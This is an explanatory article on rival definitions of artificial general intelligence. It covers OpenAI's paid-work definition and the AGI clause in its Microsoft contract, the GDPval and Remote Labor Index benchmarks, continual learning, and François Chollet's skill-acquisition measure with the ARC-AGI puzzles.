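# Competing conceptions of AGI: human-like learning across abilities versus performance on paid and benchmarked tasks

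## What the definitions of AGI disagree about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence with abilities about as broad as a person's. An AGI could play chess, hold a conversation, plan a trip, follow a film and learn a trade, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Definitions differ on how many of these things an AGI must be able to do. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they intend to build one.

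People don't agree on what counts as AGI. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Someone who replies that AGI is decades away may mean a different kind of system. Most definitions differ on whether a system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and on which tasks count.

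### Where the term came from

The oldest known use of the term AGI dates from 1997. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about the arms races that new technology might set off, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland described machines that would match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. They would acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and stand in for a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", such as managing a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle. What mattered to Gubrud was that the machines could replace people, whether or not they were conscious or built like a brain.

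Few people noticed the phrase, and it was later coined again. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage to 2001 and adds that he did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general mental ability that IQ tests try to measure, but he also saw a weakness in the word "general", since no real intelligence is totally general.

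In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) contrast the new field with "narrow AI", meaning programs that play chess, diagnose diseases or drive cars. They describe an AGI as a system that would solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of settings and learn to solve problems that were unknown to it when its makers built it. Learning was therefore part of the meaning from the start. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel go further and hold that only a system capable of learning can be intelligent.

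That was a technical usage in a small community. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the meaning has since become looser, and many people now use "AGI" for any very capable chatbot. Burnell and colleagues quote Gubrud's early definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes his range of tasks look wider than it was.

### Doing a task and learning to do it

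Suppose two people learn a game that neither has seen before. One plays it well after ten minutes, while the other needs a year to reach the same level. Anyone watching them at that point would correctly judge them equal at that game. But if they both took up a second unfamiliar game, the first person would probably learn it within hours and the other would need about another year.

Some definitions of AGI judge a system by what it can already do, and others by how quickly it learns something new. IBM's Deep Blue and Watson show the difference. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. But *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that Deep Blue could not readily use its skill on anything besides chess, and that moving Watson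 into insurance or call-center work would have taken significant reprogramming and a lot of hand-scored data. The paper compares this to performing brain surgery on a person each time she meets a new kind of task.

Adams and colleagues take their goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, who combined the two views in 2005. He wrote that real human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted engineers to achieve this by building "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special machine for each job. Later definitions have separated the two ideas. TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026) quotes a definition from Google under which AGI can "understand or learn" any intellectual task a human can, while OpenAI's definition is about outperforming humans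 at work and does not mention learning.

There is a decent case for looking only at the score. Gubrud noted that people can copy a machine and its software without putting each copy through twenty years of education. Once a slow learner has finished learning, it is as useful as a fast one, because every copy benefits from the same year of practice. An employer has no reason to care about that year unless the work keeps changing and the system has to learn new tasks every month.

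Someone can care about whether a system learns without caring how it works inside. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes and take no position on how it does so, yet they include learning among the abilities to test. An evaluator can measure learning from the outside by recording a system's score after ten minutes of practice and again after an hour. Sample efficiency is the term for how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, so a system that reaches that level in ten minutes is more sample-efficient than one that needs an hour.

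### Which tasks count

Wang (2007) describes at least four readings of "general" in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that he still updates. Critics sometimes take it to mean that a system can solve every problem. Wang writes that no AGI researcher has proposed this, and that he and Goertzel claimed only that a system should have the potential to solve any problem "given proper experience". A second reading covers every problem that a computer could solve in principle. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, fits this reading. It is precise, but no real computer can run it. A third reading, which Wang connects with his own reasoning system NARS, requires only that the system can try any problem that someone can represent to it. In the fourth and most familiar reading, an AGI can solve whatever people can solve.

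Even the human standard is less general than it looks. Pennachin and Goertzel note that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation, a difference they attribute to evolution. People are quick at seeing, moving and dealing with one another, but they struggle through many other tasks with pencil and paper. A machine that matched people task for task would need the same uneven set of strengths.

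Most current definitions then limit the list of human tasks to those that are mental, paid, or both. A definition limited to mental tasks includes helping a daughter with fractions but excludes lifting a hospital patient, while one limited to paid tasks does the reverse. Both include preparing a client's tax return, and both exclude carrying a sleeping child up to bed. The unfamiliar game counts as a mental task, but it counts as paid work only if somebody plays it for a living.

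Four abilities recur in these arguments, and ordinary life uses all of them before breakfast:

- Motor intelligence is the ability to control a body, as when someone carries a full cup of tea upstairs without spilling it.
- Visual intelligence is the ability to understand what one sees, such as recognizing the house keys when a newspaper half covers them.
- Language intelligence is the ability to use language, which includes knowing that "can you reach the salt?" is a request.
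- Logical intelligence is the ability to reason through a problem: the 8:10 train is the last one that arrives before nine, so whoever misses it will be late.

Children acquire these in a rough order. In the theory of the psychologist Jean Piaget, which Adams and colleagues use for their map of the route to AGI, infants learn to reach, grasp and walk in their first two years. Children develop language and mental images between two and six, then learn the elements of logic and number, and begin to reason about hypothetical events in adolescence. They also apply what they learned early to new situations. A child who has burned her tongue on soup will blow on her hot chocolate, and she will know what her father means when he says that the iron is hot. People who speak of human-like learning mean that the learner needs little experience, keeps what it has learned, and carries it over to other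 tasks and senses.

### Where a model's skill comes from

Today's dispute centers on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer shows the model an enormous amount of text, and often images, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights after each error to make the next prediction slightly better. Developers usually then train the model further on tasks such as programming and mathematics, where they can check its answers and strengthen whatever led to correct ones.

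After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, even while it is talking with users. Its output also depends on its context, which is everything in front of it during the current session, including the user's instructions, documents, pictures and the results of its own earlier steps. A model with fixed weights can therefore learn during a session, in the sense that it can behave differently once someone has given it the rules of a new game. What it learned is lost when the session ends, unless the harness has saved notes and supplies them again next time. The harness is the software around the model that passes it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Acquiring new knowledge during use and keeping it is called continual learning, and a model with fixed weights does not do it without outside help.

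Such a model could get the same high score on the unfamiliar game in two ways. Its training data may have held thousands of matches, so the game was unfamiliar only to the people who set the test. The model is then like the player who took a year. Or it may have read the rules, tried a few moves and worked out the rest, like the player who took ten minutes.

Burnell and colleagues recommend that testers keep their test items private, because a system that has already seen the solutions may score well without any general ability. Private items rule out memorized answers but not long practice on similar problems. A person who learns a game in ten minutes may have spent ten years playing similar games, and anyone who defines intelligence by learning has to decide whether to count those years as part of her learning time. The same question applies to a model that adapts quickly to a new task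 after training on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use and its parts are often hard to separate. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, the software built around it. The same model could be rated more intelligent because it was given a calculator.

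### How to read a timeline

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. It is usually given as the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2040 and 75% by the end of 2070. Her median is 2040, but she isn't predicting that AGI will arrive that year, since she sees a 50% chance that it still won't exist when the year ends. She also sees a 25% chance that it will arrive after 2070 or never.

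In some surveys, forecasters estimate the date of AGI on the assumption that it arrives before a cutoff, such as 2100. This assumption makes the median earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and a median of 2050 if it does. Her probability of AGI by 2050 is then half of 80%, or 40%, and she reaches 50% some years later.

A group's median is generally the middle year when its members' individual estimates are put in order, so it doesn't show how far apart those estimates are. For example, in 2007 Goertzel and Pennachin reported that the serious estimates they had heard from believers in AGI ranged from five or ten years to centuries.

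A forecast date for AGI is meaningless unless we know which event it refers to. For example, one person can consistently expect software that does most office work by 2032 and a robot that learns housework as fast as a teenager by 2050. If one definition includes all of another's requirements and adds more, its median forecast date cannot be earlier.

### The rival definitions

These are the main events that people have in mind:

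- Under the economic definition, AGI does most economically valuable work at or above human level, and OpenAI's charter of 2018 sets the bar higher, at highly autonomous systems that do such work better than people.
- METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, reserves the term in METR's *AGI* for AI that takes over nearly all work other than physical work and does it as well as an expert would, even when a complicated project runs for months.
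- Others go by money alone, and METR lists thresholds of $100 billion in profits and of 10% growth in the world economy.
- Under the learning-based definition, which the researcher François Chollet has turned into a measure, AGI acquires new skills about as efficiently as people do.
- Under the ability-profile definition, AGI matches people on every one of a list of mental abilities, and researchers have drawn up at least two lists of ten.
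- A Google DeepMind paper of 2023 treats AGI as a matter of degree, with five levels that run from "emerging", on a par with unskilled people at non-physical tasks, to "superhuman", better than every skilled person.
- Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues, who have mapped the competing definitions, would give up the human model and aim for systems that adapt quickly to new tasks.

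## AGI as paid work: OpenAI's definition and the tests built on it

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The criterion is whether a system does work such as accounting, drafting leases or answering customers better than the people who now do it for a living. The system doesn't have to be conscious or learn the way a child does.

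The idea of testing machines on paid work predates OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, who wanted engineers to build teachable machines, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who exchanges written messages with it can't tell it from a person. A machine passes Nilsson's test if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and he suggested measuring progress by the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. OpenAI's definition sets a higher standard because it requires systems to do better than people. A program that kept a shop's books about as well as an ordinary bookkeeper would meet Nilsson's standard for that job but not OpenAI's.

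### What the definition leaves open

"Most" in OpenAI's definition could refer to the number of jobs, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. Suppose a clinic employs six receptionists at $40,000 a year each and two surgeons at $400,000 each. A system that outperformed only the receptionists would do three quarters of the clinic's jobs but 23% of its work by pay. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, weights jobs by pay. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes his "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if it does a job and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI, and would use it once AI could pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

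"Economically valuable" probably means paid, although a lot of unpaid work is valuable too. A father who spends the day looking after his toddler does much the same work as a nanny, but only the nanny's hours appear in wage statistics.

The charter doesn't specify which year's jobs count. In 1950 many people operated elevators or telephone switchboards for a living, and few do now. A machine that outperformed people at most of the work of 2018 might fall short on the work of 2035, because the people it displaced would have moved into jobs it couldn't do. A system that qualified as AGI would keep qualifying if the list of jobs were fixed, but if the list changes with the economy, the system could fail to qualify ten years later without getting any worse.

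Physical work is a bigger gap. METR leaves it out of its own definition, but OpenAI's definition, read literally, covers jobs such as laying bricks and cutting hair, which would require robots.

Fletcher and Khan add that "humans" could mean the best person at a task, an average person or one picked at random. The words "highly autonomous" are vague too. An employee who asks her manager two questions a day is autonomous by most standards, but it isn't obvious how many questions a machine could ask and still count as autonomous.

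### AGI in the contract with Microsoft

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received commercial rights to its technology. Those rights were to end when OpenAI achieved AGI, so a lot of money depended on what the term meant. Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) follows the clause through seven years of company statements. The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost exactly the charter's words.

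A later agreement, from 2023, tied AGI to profit. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI achieves AGI only when its systems can generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors are entitled, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the charter's wording, so a system would have to outperform people at most work and also be able to earn the money.

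The reported wording concerns what OpenAI's systems are able to earn, though people often shorten it to "AGI means $100 billion in profits". OpenAI could therefore in principle have claimed AGI before the money came in, but it would have had to persuade Microsoft to accept its forecast when it was losing money and, as The Decoder noted, didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

In October 2025 the two companies agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. According to Microsoft (2025), its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, and until then developers could reach OpenAI's models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point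 or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to the models and products themselves ran through 2032 and now covered models built after AGI, so the verdict mattered less than before. Microsoft's announcement gave no criteria for the panel.

The panel dealt with a conflict of interest. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft stood to gain from never agreeing that it had arrived. Fletcher and Khan argue that such a threshold changes both companies' incentives even if the technology stays the same, and that it may reward delay, vagueness about what the systems can do, or a gradual shift in the definition.

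OpenAI and Microsoft announced the current terms on April 27, 2026. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Microsoft (2026) wrote that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. The Information reported that the cap is $38 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*, but Reuters could not verify the figure. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported its removal.

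In September 2026, when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Greg Brockman confirmed that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger and said it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the technology writer M.G. Siegler. The charter's definition is still in place, as Tech Trenches pointed out, but no known contract requires anyone to check whether a system meets it.

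### GDPval: tasks written by professionals

OpenAI has, however, built a test of paid work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Its tasks come from occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, the researchers picked the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. To identify the computer-based occupations, they had an AI model label every task in the US Department of Labor's occupation descriptions as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with important and frequent tasks counting for more. People in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

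They then hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. Other experts checked each task for realism, usually several times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the scores come from the 220 that OpenAI has published.

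To grade a task, an expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabeled products, one of them made by a human professional. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The model succeeds if the expert rates its product at least as good as the professional's. Graders could sometimes guess which product was which, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

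In these first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, matching or beating the professional 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's models had improved quickly, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a difference of a few points between two models may not mean much. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 products that had lost, they rated the model's version better 23% of the time. Their most common verdict was that the product was acceptable but the professional's was better. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic".

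All of these models now have successors. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed the best performance of any model in "professional work". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) reported that the launch materials contained no GDPval score, and called this odd for a company that defines AGI by economic work.

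### The Remote Labor Index: projects that freelancers had already sold

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built their test by collecting individual work projects. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They dropped categories that involve physical labor, such as local photography, and those whose results take a long time to appear or can't be judged in a web browser. They advertised in the remaining 43 categories and paid freelancers for samples of past work. After adding some projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including video games, product designs, architectural drawings, animations and data analysis.

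Each project comes with the original brief, the files a worker needs and the product the professional delivered. The professionals spent 28.9 hours on the average project and charged about $633, although half of the projects cost $200 or less. The researchers keep 230 of the 240 projects private so that AI developers can't train models on them.

Three people compare each AI product with the professional's and decide by majority whether it fulfills the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Judges took about 11 minutes per product and agreed with one another 94% of the time. Agreement was probably easy because so many products were plainly unusable, and Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as the AI products improve.

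In the first round, in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, with an automation rate of 2.5%, followed by GPT-5 at 1.7% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.8%. Manus passed mostly on cheap projects, so the work it completed was worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. The charter leaves open whether to count jobs or wages, and counting wages would have cut the best score on this test by about half.

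Some of the failures were basic. Nearly 18% of the AI products contained corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes, and in another project a house looked different from one view to the next. The agents did best at editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports and coding interactive charts. Even when both attempts at a project failed, judges generally found that newer models had come closer to finishing it.

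### Why the same model scored 39% and 1.7%

Both groups tested GPT-5, and its score on GDPval was about 23 times its score on the Remote Labor Index. One reason is that the two tests cover different kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, and their own projects lean much more toward design, audio and video. The agents also often couldn't check what they had made. A model can easily reread a memo it wrote, but it would have to play a game it designed to find faults such as a door that won't open.

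Project length also matters. The average project in the Remote Labor Index took a professional about four times as long as the average GDPval task, and within GDPval the models' win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. A longer project has more places to go wrong. Suppose a model does any one part of a project acceptably 40% of the time, and a project has four parts that must all be acceptable. If the parts are independent, the model completes only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 2.6%, of its projects. Real projects don't divide up this neatly, but the example shows how a model that is decent at individual parts can still fail at almost every project.

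The graders also answer different questions. In GDPval, an expert compares a model's report with a human's and can prefer the model's despite a small mistake if the human's is duller. In the Remote Labor Index, a judge decides whether a client would pay for the result, and usually rejects work with a missing file. Scores there also depended somewhat on the harness, with GPT-5 scoring 1.7% when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer's screen and mouse.

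The 47.6% figure describes a set of well-explained tasks that people do on a computer, so it does not mean "nearly halfway to AGI." Neither number is the share of economically valuable work that GPT-5 could do, and 2.5% is not the share of jobs at risk.

### The case for judging AI by its work

A definition of AGI based on work lets an evaluator compare a machine with a person without first settling what goes on inside either of them. People have long disagreed about what intelligence is, but they can usually agree on whether a tax return is correct. A work-based definition also concerns what most people want to know. Someone deciding whether to train as a paralegal, for example, needs to know whether software will soon draft contracts well.

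Tests of what models can do at work also give governments earlier warning of AI's economic effects than statistics on adoption and growth. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that such statistics show a technology's effects late, since electricity and computers took years or even decades to spread through the economy. But the tests alone can't predict the effect on employment, which, as METR notes, also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and on regulatory barriers.

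Paid work is varied enough that doing most of it would be evidence of general ability. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of human calculators, who did sums for a living until electronic calculators replaced them. The people could retrain for other work, but the machines could only calculate. An AI that could do all of today's remote work, without having simply practiced for the test, would probably have many of people's general skills, and so could learn new jobs too. On this view, economic tests measure general intelligence indirectly.

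### What a wage can't tell you about a machine

Economic value depends on the market as well as on ability. When translation software becomes cheap, a translator's pay may fall by half even though she translates as well as before. This objection is decisive against the $100 billion profit figure. A company could reach it with a mediocre but widely used product, while a company with a brilliant product could fall short because competitors sell the same thing for less. Fletcher and Khan also wonder how one would show that the AI itself had generated the profit.

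The charter's definition depends less on prices, because it uses economic value only to pick the tasks and then compares how well machines and humans do them. But prices still affect which tasks are picked. If software makes a kind of work almost free, that work shrinks as a share of total pay and counts for less in a test weighted by money, so a machine that does the work very successfully could lower its own score.

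A machine can also replace a worker without being any better than she is. Self-checkout tills are slower than a good cashier, and supermarkets buy them anyway. Patwardhan and colleagues did the sums for an expert who lets a model try a task once, reviews the result and does the work herself if it isn't good enough. The time she should expect to spend is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the time she needs to review its product, w is the model's win rate and H is the time she would need to do the task from scratch. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time. That comes to 4.5 + 109 + 246, or about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. By the same method the cost falls from $361 to about $307.

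GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as the expert, but almost all of that advantage disappears when someone has to check its work. Still, a model that loses most of its comparisons can save money, and by this formula it starts to save time once it wins more than about 28% of them. GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down. Firms may therefore cut jobs well before any system outperforms people at most work, so widespread layoffs wouldn't prove that AGI had arrived.

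The calculations leave out the cost of serious mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures, or nearly two in every hundred tasks, as catastrophic, for example because the model had insulted a customer or given a wrong diagnosis. If the reviewer missed these failures and each cost more than about $3,000, the losses would exceed the entire saving.

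The Remote Labor Index handles cost more strictly. Its researchers calculate how much less the whole set of projects would cost if a client always picked the cheapest acceptable version, human or AI. An unacceptable product counts as infinitely expensive, so no discount can make up for it. This rule is fair to the freelancers, but it probably misses some of AI's effects on them, since many clients would accept a slightly worse logo if it cost two dollars.

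### The rest of the job

In both tests, the model gets a complete description of what to do. A bookkeeper's monthly report could be a task in GDPval, but her job also includes noticing that a supplier has billed twice, knowing which colleague to call about it, and remembering that the owner hates pie charts. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on communication between people, private data, companies' own software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues left out work with clients, such as tutoring, and work in teams, such as managing a project. More generally, Fletcher and Khan argue that benchmarks mostly test "closed worlds", where the goal and the rules are clear, while claims about AGI imply that a system can cope when they aren't.

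Patwardhan and colleagues tested a small part of this. They cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A new employee would struggle too, but after six months she would know most of that context without being told.

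Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks this is the main obstacle. In a 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, he argued that employees are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice. He had spent many hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, for instance by tidying transcripts. They did a passable job, but he couldn't coach them to do better. He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils who each get one attempt. After a mistake, the teacher sends the pupil away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never held a saxophone. None of the pupils would learn to play well just by reading the instructions, however good they became.

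The writer Kevin Kelly makes a similar argument in his essay *Three Modes of Cognition* (The Technium, 2026). He thinks that language models are already far better than people at knowledge and reasoning drawn from books, but that AI agents can't hold a real job because they don't learn from their mistakes, while a less brilliant employee gets a little better every day.

If Patel and Kelly are right, OpenAI's economic definition is closer to the learning-based one than it looks, because a system would need continual learning to do most whole jobs rather than just most tasks. It might not have to learn as quickly as a person, since its copies could share what they learned.

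The simplest way around the problem without changing a model's weights is to give the model more to read. A model with a long enough context could read a company's emails, old reports and meeting notes before starting work, and so begin with much of what a colleague of six months knows. GPT-5 did worse when requests were shortened, which supports this approach up to a point because it shows how much a model gains from the right background. But for the full requests, somebody had already worked out what information the model needed and written it down. Much of what employees learn never gets into a document, such as what time of day the finance director is easiest to deal with.

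A model can also save notes from one session to the next. OpenAI has let ChatGPT store some facts about users since 2024, so Kelly's claim that it forgets a correction by the next conversation is too sweeping. Patwardhan and colleagues in effect tested written notes. After GPT-5 kept making the same formatting errors, they wrote a page of general instructions that told it which characters to avoid and had it inspect its work as images before handing it in. Black squares, which had appeared in over half of its PDF files, disappeared. The share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%, and its overall win rate rose by five percentage points.

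The notes fixed a fault that one sentence could describe and modestly improved one that takes an eye for layout, which is a fair picture of what notes could do in 2025. People had also spotted the errors and written the notes, as Patel's saxophone teacher does. By 2026 harnesses could do more of this themselves. TechRepublic reports that Nvidia reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar problems, by giving Claude Opus 5 an elaborate memory and other tools. The model alone scored about 30%. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the memory, and a puzzle takes much less time than a job. But the result is strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can do far better at something new when the software around it keeps good records.

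The remaining option is to retrain the model often, so that each year's lessons are in the weights by the next. GPT-5's win rate on GDPval was about three times GPT-4o's, which shows how much successive models can improve at office work in general. In 2026 OpenAI claimed that Astra beat its predecessor at software engineering while costing about 57% less per completed task. This kind of retraining makes a model better at accounting in general but doesn't teach it about a particular firm's accounts. A developer could train a separate copy for each firm, but new training can damage older skills, and many firms wouldn't want to hand over their records. Kelly puts the interval between major retrainings at about a year, so a model could keep making the same mistake for that long.

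None of this is continual learning in Patel's sense, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on one of the ability-profile tests. It may still be enough for many jobs. Kelly concedes that some work, such as answering questions, needs little besides knowledge. An evaluator could find out which jobs need more by giving a model the same position for three months, correcting it as a manager would, and comparing its last week's work with its first. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, every task starts afresh, so a model can't raise its score by learning from its mistakes.

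## AGI as efficient learning of new tasks: Chollet's measure and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet objected to grading machines on finished work years before GDPval and the Remote Labor Index existed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence because developers with enough resources can make a system as skilled as they like. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns instead, which led to both the learning-based definition of AGI and the ARC-AGI tests.

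### Two ways to buy skill

Developers can make a system skilled at a task by building in knowledge. Suppose an engineer writes a chatbot by typing in an answer to every question she expects. The chatbot may answer those questions very well, but the intelligence behind the answers is hers, and the chatbot won't be able to answer a question she didn't think of.

They can also raise a system's skill by giving it more data. Chollet's example is a program that stores a huge number of game situations, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored situations it could master any video game, but it would still be useless at the next one. He thought that the neural networks of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.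 It could beat top players, but within days of its release to the public, people who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

People infer intelligence from skill because this usually works for humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a chess champion must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess that well can probably learn a lot of other things. The inference fails for a program such as Deep Blue. Chollet accepts, though, that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the machine to do a particular task.

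### The definition and the formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of its priors, its experience and the generalization difficulty of the tasks. Each term has a technical meaning:

- Scope is the set of tasks on which someone compares the systems. Chollet doesn't believe in intelligence that works on every conceivable problem. He compares it to physical fitness: a very fit person can run, swim and climb, but can't survive on Venus. For human-like AI, he would use tasks that matter to people.
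- Priors are whatever the system already knows about a task when it starts. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a model that has read every novel ever written gets no penalty for it in a geometry puzzle.
- Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while it learns. If one learner needs ten rounds of practice and another needs a hundred rounds of the same practice, the slower learner has used more experience.
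- Generalization difficulty is how far the test departs from the practice. It is close to zero for a driver who takes her test on the streets where she had her lessons, and much higher if she takes it in a country that drives on the other side.

In simplified form, the formula is

I = average over the tasks of V × S × G / (P + E)

where V is the value someone places on a task, S is the skill the system reaches, G is the generalization difficulty, P is the priors and E is the experience. The full version also averages over the different courses of practice that a system might happen to get.

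Suppose two systems learn a new board game and both end up winning 80% of their matches, so S is 0.8. Let V be 1, G be 0.5 and P be 0.1 for both. The quick learner uses 0.3 units of experience and the slow learner uses 3.9:

- quick learner: 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.0
- slow learner: 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 3.9) = 0.1

They play equally well, but by this measure the quick learner is ten times as intelligent. One unit of experience is the amount of relevant information in a complete solution to the game. The slow learner can use more than one unit because it needs to see the same information several times, and each repetition counts until it has learned that information.

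Now suppose a programmer writes most of the winning strategy into a third system, so it needs hardly any practice. Its priors are 0.9 and its experience is 0.1. Generalization difficulty falls to, say, 0.05, because Chollet measures it against what the developers already put in. The result is 0.8 × 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.04, the lowest of the three.

Chollet measures all this information by the length of computer programs. If the shortest program that plays the game well is 1,000 characters long, and the shortest one that can draw on everything in the untrained system is 900, the system's priors are 0.1. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the formula for a real model. Chollet offers it as a guide to building tests. He recommends comparing how much experience systems with similar priors need to reach the same level of skill.

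Some people will find the definition too narrow. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. An elderly judge, for example, may take months to learn to use a new phone but immediately see what is wrong with a contract. Under Chollet's definition, her legal judgment is the product of intelligence she used decades ago.

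### Puzzles made of colored squares

Chollet's paper came with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles, nearly all designed by hand, and he kept 200 private. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker gets a new first grid and has at most three attempts to draw the second grid that the rule produces, which must be exactly right, including its size.

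In one puzzle, the first grid contains several small shapes, and the second contains only the shape that appears most often in the first. A person can work out this rule from a few examples without having seen anything like it before. The puzzles use no words or cultural symbols, only what psychologists call core knowledge: the ideas that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, along with small numbers and basic geometry. Infants seem to have this knowledge from birth or soon after, so Chollet hoped that people and machines could start with roughly equal prior knowledge.

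ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% by briefly retraining a model on each puzzle's examples. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, also made large gains around then.

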